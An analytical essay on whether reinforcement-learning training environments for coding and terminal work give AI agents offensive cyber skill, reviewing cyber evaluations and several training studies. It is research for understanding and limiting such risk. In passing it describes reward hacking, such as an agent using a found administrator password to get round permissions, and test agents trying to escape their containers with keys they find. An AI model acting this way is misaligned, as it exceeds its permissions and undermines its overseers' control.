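# Reinforcement learning environments with real tools as a source of offensive cyber skill

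## Training environments, offensive skill and what would count as transfer

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to turn language models into agents, which repeatedly issue commands to a computer and read the output. The agents practise in training environments, which are working computer systems with a task and an automatic grader. Many of the tasks are ordinary technical work, such as fixing bugs or configuring servers, and people who break into computers do much of the same work. This raises the question of whether agents that practise the legitimate version also get better at intrusion, and whether developers can limit this by choosing and designing the environments differently.

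The public evidence supports a qualified yes to both questions. General training in coding and terminal work strengthens abilities that an intrusion also needs, and at least one of the strongest hacking models of 2026 came from training its developer describes as general. But the transfer is uneven, and a model can write software very well and still do poorly at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Leaving hacking material out of training lowers the skill without removing it. It is far less clear how much each kind of task contributes, because developers seldom publish the comparison that would show it.

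### How an agent learns from an environment

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use training environments. They describe a task as an instruction and a grader, and the environment as everything the agent can act on, such as files, programs or a simulated website. The environment often comes as a container, a package of software that runs apart from the rest of the machine.

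Suppose the task is to repair a web service that has started returning errors. The agent receives a short instruction (restore the service without losing the stored data) and a command line inside the sandbox. It opens the log, finds that the service cannot reach its database, reads the configuration, corrects a wrong address, restarts the service and requests a page to see whether the repair worked. After each command, the sandbox returns text that the agent uses to choose the next one. When the agent stops, the grader sends its own requests to the service, compares the responses with the expected ones and checks that the data survived. The grader then converts the result into a number, the reward.

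A model can learn very little from one score, so the training software runs the same task several times and compares the attempts. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used eight attempts per task when they trained an open-weight model at the data company Surge AI. The update makes the text the model wrote in an attempt more likely if that attempt scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The calculation excludes the computer's replies, so the model isn't rewarded for predicting them.

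If all of a model's attempts at a task earn the same reward, it learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries. Partial credit for half-finished work loosens this requirement. Still, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally. This is one reason the same environments may teach a strong model something about intrusion without teaching a weak model anything.

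The grader in Mehta and colleagues' terminal tasks checks the final state of the environment. The agent never sees these checks, so it has to test its own work, which is good engineering practice. But the grader would also pass a trick that leaves the machine in the same state as a proper repair.

### What offensive skill consists of

Offensive skill is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to move through a network without permission. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a seven-stage model of an attack from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which runs from reconnaissance through exploitation to the attacker's final objective. Some of the work in these stages is specific to security: spotting flaws that the programmers missed, staying hidden from defenders, and turning a known flaw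 into a working attack, which is called exploit development. The rest is ordinary systems engineering, which involves reading other people's code, working out why a program misbehaves, using the command line, following a plan for hours and trying something else when a step fails.

The testing company Irregular left general skills out of its list of capabilities to evaluate. The April 2025 version of its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* covers reconnaissance, developing malicious tools, using tools, staying undetected and the various ways of gaining entry. It excludes coding, as well as agentic reasoning, planning and orchestration, because Irregular considers none of these unique to security. Irregular grants that coding skill and cyber capability probably correlate in AI systems, but objects that one could argue for testing English on the same grounds, which would leave no good place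 to stop.

That rule is reasonable for a list of security tests, but it would mislead a study of transfer. Irregular remarks that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back in attack scenarios. If so, training that improved only planning would raise the success rate of attacks, but an inventory of purely security-specific abilities would show no change. Some of the listed abilities also overlap with general ones. Irregular concedes that writing malicious tools has much in common with general coding, and another entry on its list, using an operating system's built-in programs for an attack, relies on general command-line skill.

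OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in its risk framework, covers both kinds of ability. A model qualifies if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws across many hardened systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A model could conceivably come close to meeting the second criterion with middling exploit development and excellent planning.

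### Three ways training could produce it

The simplest possibility is that training improves general abilities and the model already has the security knowledge. Pretraining text contains a great deal about software flaws, and a model may lack only the persistence to use it. Mehta and colleagues concluded that their coding training had passed on a way of finishing work, since the base model already had most of the domain knowledge. They did not study hacking, so extending their conclusion to intrusion is an inference. Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos Preview also supports this explanation. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If general ability is the main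 source, removing security tasks from training will do little to reduce offensive skill, and the only effective measure would be to limit the abilities that customers pay for.

Alternatively, the general training mix may include security tasks. Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of command-line work, lists security among its domains, alongside system administration and data science, and developers build training tasks in the same style. They also buy tasks in bulk from outside firms, typically for $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain. A developer that reports no special cyber training may mean only that nobody assembled a cyber dataset, so an unknown number of its "terminal tasks" could still be security tasks. In that case, developers can simply count the security tasks and remove them, much as Moonshot, a Chinese developer, cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1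 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

A task unrelated to security can also teach intrusion if the agent earns its reward by getting round an obstacle. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. In their examples, which are mild, a model looks up the solution or reads a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed the bug. In the case of the broken web service, however, the agent might lack permission to change the configuration and find an administrator's password in a forgotten file. If it uses the password to restore the service, the grader gives full reward. Over thousands of tasks, rewards like that would reinforce probing for ways past restrictions. Deleting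 every task with "security" in its label would not prevent this, because the designer has to repair the permissions and the grader.

These explanations do not exclude one another, and a large training run probably contains all three.

### Skill, habit and access

Whether a trained agent ever breaks into anything depends on its skill, its habits and its access. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines capability, or skill, using the philosophical idea that a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Habit is what the agent tends to do in practice, including when nobody has asked for an attack. Access is what it can reach, such as the internet, stored passwords and other machines. The safety lab Apollo Research separated the same elements in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), calling them capabilities, propensities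 and available affordances, and recommended an audit before anyone changes what a system has access to.

Designers can influence skill, habit and access. The choice of tasks affects skill, and habit depends on what the grader rewards and penalises. Access depends on network rules and permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that a designer who must grant a resource can still narrow what the agent may do with it. For example, an agent that repairs one web service needs permission to restart that service, but not control of the whole machine.

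Limits on access protect outside systems during training, but they don't stop the agent from learning inside the sandbox. After release, they hold only where the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose what to connect it to and retrain its behavior. For these models, the developer's main remaining control is over which skills training includes or leaves out.

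As for habit, Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that production reinforcement learning, the kind companies use on their products, increases reward-seeking. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, described agents under test that try to escape their container with whatever keys they find there. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing and had given its agents additional training, so his remark is weak evidence about models in general. It does show how habit and access combine, since the keys were within the agents' reach.

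### How evaluators measure the skill

The oldest of the common tests is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the agent has to exploit a staged weakness to recover a hidden string. The string makes grading easy and each challenge is small, so evaluators can run dozens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Even these challenges test particular skills in isolation, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out. They don't test whether an agent can combine many steps into an operation.

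A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can safely attempt a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, emphasizes that they require agents to chain different capabilities over long sequences, so planning and recovery matter a great deal. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes what The Last Ones omits. The agent starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the builders included a route that leads to the end.

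AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

However, it is hard to tell from a range score why an agent stopped. An agent that stops at step 17 may lack a particular exploit, or it may have lost track of what it was doing. AISI had this problem with a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

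Exploit tests are narrower. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent one of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the agent gets towards a working exploit. The agent does not have to discover the flaw, reach the target or do anything once inside. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark cannot register further improvement. The technology firm noze, in its commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the training text may have included published discussion of them. The two scores don't establish which, but a study of transfer would do better to use the recent flaws.

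Tests on real products avoid planted weaknesses altogether. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company ran OpenAI's model on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, where it solved 86 of 226 challenges against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also ran two other suites, and the results bear on the division between general and security-specific ability:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
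|---|---|---|
| Long scenarios that need planning and recovery | 27% | 59% |
| Narrow tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Narrow tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The large gain came where an agent has to plan and recover from failures. Two of the narrow categories had little room to improve, so their small gains mean little. Evasion had plenty of room but hardly improved. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if general ability were driving the improvement, though the two models may differ in many other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators had neglected evasion, along with persistence, an attacker's ability to keep a foothold once inside.

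### What would settle the question of cause

None of these scores shows where a skill came from. Finding that out requires comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included certain material. Ideally, the model would also be tested before either kind of training. For example, a model might solve 20% of a set of intrusion tasks at the start, 50% after reinforcement learning on general tasks, and 60% when the mix also contains security tasks. General training would then account for 30 of the 40 points gained.

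When comparing training with and without security tasks, the version without them needs an equal amount of other practice, or the comparison will partly measure the length of training. Security tasks may also help more in a model that already plans well, in which case the gain can't be divided into fixed shares for security training and planning ability. To find out what rewarded workarounds contribute, an experimenter would have to hold the tasks constant and vary the graders and permissions, because those determine which workarounds are possible and rewarded. The much more common before-and-after test can show that a training run had an effect, but not which tasks caused it.

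Comparisons between finished models from different companies are weaker still, because the models differ in many ways at once. One difference is pretraining data. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument by Yue and colleagues that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks comes from making a model choose more often the solutions it could already produce. If so, a model with more security text in its pretraining would gain more from identical environments. Barber and Denain also report that developers reuse successful attempts from environments as examples in mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and post-training. A developer that removes hacking tasks from reinforcement learning may therefore still have successful attempts at them in its mid-training data.

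Model size is another confounder. Larger models tend to be better at both coding and security, so the two scores would rise together across models of different sizes even if training in one skill did not improve the other.

Mehta and colleagues note that scores vary substantially with the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, prompts and control loop. On each benchmark, they used the same harness for both versions of their model. But even with the same harness, the untrained model scored 31.0% on one coding benchmark's public leaderboard and 26.5% in their own run. A gap of four or five points between two models on a test of about a hundred tasks may therefore be noise.

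The token budget, the amount of text an agent may read and write before the evaluator stops it, can matter more than any of this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity, with budgets far above the usual ones. Scores on the cyber tests kept rising with the budget, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A small budget can therefore hide a real difference between two versions of a model. It can also exaggerate a difference, because an agent trained to use fewer tokens will finish more tasks before the cut-off, even if the earlier version would have finished them with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

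The last confounder is refusal, and it is the one most likely to be mistaken for a lack of skill. A model that declines to attack scores the same as one that tries and fails. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models they tested. Kimi K3, the Chinese model in the comparison, attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place. The problem is worst when a developer removes hacking data and also trains the model to refuse. Either measure could then have lowered the score, so an evaluator has to read the transcripts to see whether the agent tried.

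## Surge AI's 2026 training run: coding practice that carried over to new tasks

Comparing a single model before and after training avoids several of these confounders, because both versions have the same pretraining and size. Mehta and colleagues published a detailed comparison of this kind in October 2026. They gave Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model from Moonshot, one round of reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks, then compared it with the original on six outside benchmarks. The trained version scored higher on all six, including on work that looked quite unlike its training tasks. None of the six tests hacking, so the study bears only on the first half of the argument about intrusion, that practice on one set of technical tasks changes how an agent handles others.

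All three authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data, and the tasks came from the company's own collections. Surge AI benefits commercially if a small set of expert-written tasks improves a model broadly. The paper does report pass counts and confidence intervals for every benchmark, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is for each gain.

### The tasks and the reward

In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent receives a real software project, frozen at a particular version, and a request for a specific change. Two sets of tests grade the result. The first set, which the agent never sees, tests the requested behaviour. These tests fail on the original code and pass on the task author's solution. The second set checks that existing behaviour still works. In the other 700 tasks, the agent gets a working computer environment and has to produce something in it, and hidden checks score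 the final state.

The reward is the fraction of requested checks that an attempt passes, unless the attempt breaks existing behaviour, in which case it is zero:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests of existing behaviour pass}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

Here *N* is the number of requested checks and *F*ⱼ is the result of check *j*, from 0 for a failure to 1 for a pass. The term in brackets equals 1 if every test of existing behaviour passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores 0. The terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward is the fraction alone.

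To compare the eight attempts at a task, the training software calculates an advantage for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four attempts pass 6 of 12 checks and each get a reward of 0.5. Three others pass none, and one passes all 12 but breaks an old feature, so these four get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.25. The half-finished attempts therefore each get an advantage of +1, while the other four, including the one that did everything the user asked for, each get −1.

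Had the reward been pass or fail, all eight of those attempts would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if each attempt passes with probability *q*, all eight get the same result with probability *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸. This happens in 43% of groups for a task the model solves one time in ten, and in 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. Pass-or-fail grading therefore wastes most of the computing used on the hardest tasks. With partial credit, the software can still rank eight failures by how far each one got.

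In a short run of 216 updates, Kimi K2.7 Code went through the tasks once. The updates changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model's original trillion parameters. The model trained only on its own attempts and their grades, without an earlier imitation stage in which it would have copied another model's successful attempts.

### Gains on six benchmarks

Some of the benchmarks closely resemble the training tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tests fixes to existing projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses command-line tasks in the format on which Surge AI modeled its terminal tasks. DeepSWE tests the ability to add larger new features. SWE-Marathon differs most from the training because its tasks require building complete systems, with up to ten hours allowed per attempt.

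| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 (60.1%) | 474 of 731 (64.8%) | 4.7 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 (31.0%) | 49 of 113 (43.4%) | 12.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 (67.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 14.6 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 10.7 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 (0.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 7.6 | 0.029 |
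| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | 20.0 | 0.089 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Three of the six rows meet that standard, and two of those, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, consist largely of the same tasks. DeepSWE would also meet it (p = 0.008) if the baseline were Surge AI's own run of the untrained model, which scored lower than the public figure in the table. The p-values are not corrected for testing six benchmarks.

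The combined evidence is much stronger. When Mehta and colleagues pool the five independent task sets, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one, they find an average gain of 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 11, p < 0.001). On the three sets that appeared after Surge AI had collected its training data, p is 0.004. The training almost certainly helped, but how much it helped on any one benchmark is much less certain. For example, the headline 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon amounts to four extra tasks.

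Surge AI's scores each come from one run of the benchmark, and all depend on a single training run. A second training run with different random choices might have done better or worse, and the confidence intervals don't account for that. The baselines for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. Surge AI did not run the Terminal-Bench 2.1 baseline itself, so the 14.6 points include any difference between its set-up and that of Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the baseline. A second firm, Vals AI, got almost the same baseline (67.0%), which is some reassurance. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled p-value rises to 0.02. On Terminal-Bench 3, Surge AI left out eight runs of the trained model because the harness had failed. Counting them as failures would lower the model's score from 12.1% to 10.8%.

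How good the trained model looks also depends heavily on the version of Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's developers report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3. The trained Kimi scored 82.0% and 12.1%, nearly matching it on the older test but reaching only about a third of its score on the newer one. The harnesses differ, which may explain part of this. On version 4, the trained Kimi solved 7.6% of tasks, while the best score listed on *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a benchmark page from Snorkel AI, another data company, is 64.8%. The run made the model much more reliable on moderately difficult tasks, but it still failed most of the hardest ones.

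That is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. The study gave each version one attempt per task, so it can't confirm this. The untrained model might have solved some of the same tasks in a hundred attempts. That possibility matters more for intrusion than for ordinary programming, because many attackers can keep trying after repeated failures, and a model that succeeds one time in fifty may already be useful to them.

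### Four working habits

To find out what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from each version of the model. The untrained model had usually failed narrowly. In its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests of requested behaviour, and 84% of the attempts broke nothing that had worked before.

The trained model missed fewer requirements. One task, built on the web framework FastAPI, had 20 requirements. The untrained model wrote nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, contrary to requirement 18, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model placed them correctly and passed all 137. It also wrote tests that were better able to reveal its own mistakes. On a task that required a feature to work for both named and anonymous functions, the untrained model handled only anonymous functions and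 tested only those. The trained model started with the specification's example of a named function, then tried variants that might show it had misread the specification.

Training also made the model more careful to preserve what already worked. When asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, the untrained model succeeded partly by deleting two components it should have kept. The trained model first noted what had to stay. Finally, the model became better at producing its own evidence when none was supplied. One SWE-Marathon task called for a program to decompress files, but the environment had no reference version to check it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make test files and check whether they decompressed correctly.

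Surge AI links each habit to a property of the training. Every requirement had its own checks, so skipping one reduced the reward. The agent could not see the grader's tests, so it had to think of its own. On repository tasks, a single regression reduced the reward to zero. No task came with a model answer. Despite the extra care, the agent took fewer steps after training. On DeepSWE the median attempt took 98 steps, compared with 150 before training, and on Terminal-Bench 3 it took 78, compared with 102.

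Mehta and colleagues concluded from these comparisons that the model had learned a way of finishing work rather than new domain knowledge. This is convincing for DeepSWE, since passing 86% of the hidden tests evidently requires knowledge of the programming language and the framework. It is less convincing for the hard terminal tasks. The near-miss figures cover only DeepSWE, and on Terminal-Bench 3 the untrained model solved one task of 74, with no count of how close it came on the rest. They also drew their pairs from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so the pairs were bound to show it doing something right and don't show how often it does the same elsewhere.

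### Office work that improved programming

In an earlier experiment from the same company, the training tasks differed more from the test tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a different open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a gain of only two or three tasks.

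In the companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in habit when they compared both versions' attempts at all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% for the original, and its average solution added 112 lines, down from 416. It solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, but the net gain was about 42, so it must also have failed around 35 that the original had solved.

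The whole effect can't be credited to reinforcement learning. The untrained Qwen model rarely finished an office task, so the team first had it imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, and some of the better habits may have come from Kimi. Low-scoring attempts also received a minimum reward if they used tools and finished normally, which directly encourages persistence. The training included no software engineering, but its categories did include terminals and bash, the standard Linux command language. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare office work with an equal amount of programming practice, so their result doesn't show how much office work would match a given amount of programming practice.

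Other groups have seen similar transfer. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that, across 17 benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter model trained in synthetic tool-using environments made its largest gains on long search and coding tasks.

### From finishing work to breaking in

The habits in the Surge AI study would also be useful to an intruder. An agent attacking a network has to keep its goal in view over hundreds of commands, check whether a step worked when the response is ambiguous, and avoid disturbing services whose failure would alert the owner. Terminal tasks are especially close to this kind of work. Epoch AI notes that they require a model to understand the state of a computer, including its files and running processes, and to plan steps that nobody has spelled out.

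All 1,700 training tasks came with a written description of a correct result. A person searching for an unknown flaw has no such description, and a model that has learned to satisfy a specification has not necessarily learned to notice what the specification's author overlooked. The closest habit to that is looking for cases that would disprove one's own interpretation, which good testers and good attackers both do. If the paper's account is right, this kind of training would probably help more with long operations, where agents fail by losing track of what they are doing, than with exploit development.

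The study's scores can't test that prediction, even though the three versions of Terminal-Bench include security tasks. Snorkel AI counts eight security tasks among the 89 in version 2.0, and version 2.1 repairs 28 tasks without replacing the set. The trained Kimi solved 13 more tasks on version 2.1 than the public baseline. At least five of those 13 would have to come from other fields, even if training had taken it from solving none of the eight security tasks to solving all of them. The untrained model could probably already solve several of the eight, since it could solve two-thirds of the whole set. The security score might equally have stayed flat or fallen, with gains in other fields hiding this.

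Mehta and colleagues give no breakdown by domain in the main text or the appendix, though one would settle this point. They also don't list the subjects of their 700 terminal tasks, so some of the training may have concerned security. Refusals further complicate results on the newer versions of Terminal-Bench. Its developers dropped two tasks from version 4 because models refused them, and they name refusals as one of the main remaining sources of error, but they don't say which subjects led to refusals.

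Two experiments by other groups measured something closer to offensive skill. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which is long technical work unrelated to security. They then tested it on SEC-bench, a set of 300 software security tasks. It solved 23, up from 15 for the same model just before the reinforcement learning. On the tasks built from publicly catalogued flaws, it went from 7 of 200 to 9, and on those from OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service, from 8 of 100 to 14. The increase is consistent with transfer, but *KLong* reports no significance test, and a difference of eight tasks in 300 could easily be chance.

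The other experiment, *unix-ctf* (2026), trained a model on automatically generated tasks in the use of Unix systems and counted how many of 100 capture-the-flag challenges it solved before and after. The total rose from 23 to 32. The gains were uneven:

| Type of challenge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 14 of 33 | 14 of 33 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Forensics | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
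| Cryptography | 3 | 4 |
| Exploiting programs and websites | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The model got better at challenges that take several steps of investigation but failed some trivial one-line puzzles it had solved before. It made no progress on exploitation, though six challenges are far too few to rule it out. This again looks like an improvement in method, but a fragile one, because a second version that went through an imitation stage before the reinforcement learning solved 23 challenges, the same number as the original model. Judging by the name *unix-ctf*, the practice tasks may also have had the same format as the challenges, in which case the two were more alike than office work and programming are.

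Together, these results make it plausible that coding practice improves intrusion skill, but they don't show by how much. Developers disagree about this. The Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo papers, which describe training small models on hacking challenges, state that coding practice doesn't carry over to security, while Moonshot says that coding skill does generalise to it.

Surge AI's reward also bears on whether designers can limit what an agent learns. A repository attempt earned nothing if it damaged existing behaviour, so restraint was part of success, and the trained model's care with the website's components is the kind of conduct such a reward should encourage. The reward had no such condition on the 700 terminal tasks, where an agent can act on a whole machine. An agent that changed something it should have left alone would have lost no reward unless one of the hidden checks happened to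 cover it. A designer could add checks on permissions, stored passwords and files outside the task. It is unknown how much restraint these would teach, because Surge AI did not train a version without the penalty, and the untrained model already left existing behaviour intact in most of its failures.

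## Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo: small models trained on hacking challenges

The main published evidence that coding practice does not teach hacking comes from two papers of August 2025, which the same five researchers wrote while working at Amazon. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training small open-weight models on transcripts of hacking challenges and concludes that software-engineering skills do not transfer to security. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim and adds a second set of security training material. Hacking practice clearly helped the models, but the claim that coding skills do not transfer is much weaker, because it rests on a single comparison in which one of the coding models could barely follow instructions.

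### What hacking practice did for small models

Both projects trained models to imitate transcripts of larger models solving challenges, without reinforcement learning. Cyber-Zero's 9,464 transcripts were all simulated, so no real computer had run the commands. CTF-Dojo supplied only 486 transcripts, but they recorded real attempts at 274 challenges in working environments.

The researchers tested the models on the same 323 capture-the-flag challenges from three benchmarks. InterCode-CTF is at high-school level, NYU CTF Bench at university level, and Cybench comes from professional competitions. An agent had at most 40 turns per challenge. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved the following numbers:

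| Qwen3-32B | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 9 | 2 | 22.0% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 33.4% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 31.9% |

The smaller versions improved too. Qwen3-8B went from 13.3% to 23.2% with Cyber-Zero and to 18.9% with CTF-Dojo. Qwen3-14B went from 20.1% to 29.1% with Cyber-Zero and to 25.7% with CTF-Dojo.

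Gains of more than 30 challenges are too large to put down to chance, but it is harder to say what the models learned. They learned in part to avoid getting stuck. Before Cyber-Zero training, Qwen3-8B repeated the same action three times in a row in 46.4% of its attempts, compared with 19.2% afterwards. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 17.4% to 7.4%. The transcripts also followed the format of the test harness, so the models practised using the interface as well as hacking. Training on the same number of transcripts about another subject, in the same format, might have produced part of the gain, but neither paper includes that comparison.

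The small amount of data in CTF-Dojo suggests something similar. It improved Qwen3-32B almost as much as Cyber-Zero did, with about a twentieth of the transcripts. 486 examples seem too few to contain most of the security knowledge needed for 323 other challenges, so the model had probably acquired much of it in pretraining. The two smaller models gained only about 60% as much from CTF-Dojo as from Cyber-Zero, perhaps because they started with less knowledge. If a developer leaves hacking tasks out of an open-weight model's training, other people may therefore be able to add the skill back with little data. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes it easier to train capable hacking agents.

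The overall scores are a weak measure of exploit development, because only 42 of the 323 challenges involve exploiting a program and 24 involve exploiting a website. Most of the others are puzzles in cryptography, forensics or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Models were also weakest at exploitation. On CTF-Dojo's own challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 41.2% of the cryptography tasks but only 14.7% of those that involved exploiting a program.

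### The one test of failed transfer

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether coding practice helps by running two models on the same challenges. One was SWE-agent-LM, an open-weight coding agent that another group had fine-tuned to fix problems in software projects. The other was a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that training. They then trained both models on the Cyber-Zero transcripts and tested them again.

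| 32-billion-parameter model | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 62 | 9 | 4 | 23.2% |
| SWE-agent-LM | 31 | 8 | 2 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 after Cyber-Zero | 65 | 19 | 6 | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM after Cyber-Zero | 65 | 13 | 7 | 26.3% |

The seven-billion-parameter SWE-agent-LM solved none of the challenges, while the Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 10.8%. Zhuo and colleagues concluded from these results that debugging and code completion skills do not transfer to security.

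If coding practice had merely taught the smaller SWE-agent-LM nothing about security, it should still have solved about as many challenges as the comparison model. Its score of zero should have raised the suspicion that something else was wrong. When Zhuo and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the model was failing to follow basic instructions. They attribute this to severe overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted so closely to its coding tasks that it could not cope with anything else. This is a real harm of narrow training, but it is different from the paper's finding, because a model that can't operate the harness can't show whether its coding skills would have been useful.

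The larger SWE-agent-LM could follow basic instructions but solved 34 fewer challenges than Qwen2.5. InterCode-CTF, the easiest benchmark, accounted for 31 of that difference. On the two harder benchmarks combined, SWE-agent-LM solved 10 challenges and Qwen2.5 solved 13, which is no detectable difference. Both models failed almost all of the harder challenges, so those two benchmarks could hardly have shown positive or negative transfer.

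The last two rows of the table show that the two models finished nearly level after the same hacking practice. The smaller pair did too (16.7% and 16.8%). SWE-agent-LM's losses were evidently easy to reverse, which fits a problem with the unfamiliar harness better than a lasting loss of ability. But once that problem had gone, SWE-agent-LM still had no advantage over the model without its training. This lack of advantage is the best evidence in the paper for Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion, but they don't use it.

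Badly chosen transcripts can do similar damage even when the subject is hacking. In a side experiment, Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on a poorer set of hacking transcripts, and its score on InterCode-CTF fell from 60.4% to 34.1%. The drop is better explained by the quality of the transcripts than by a failure of hacking practice to improve hacking skill.

It is also unclear which model served as the baseline. SWE-agent-LM was trained from Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming. *Cyber-Zero* labels the baseline Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general version, but the CTF-Dojo paper lists identical scores under Qwen2.5-Coder, so one of the labels must be wrong. If the baseline was the general version, the result mixes the effect of the coding practice with any difference between the two starting models.

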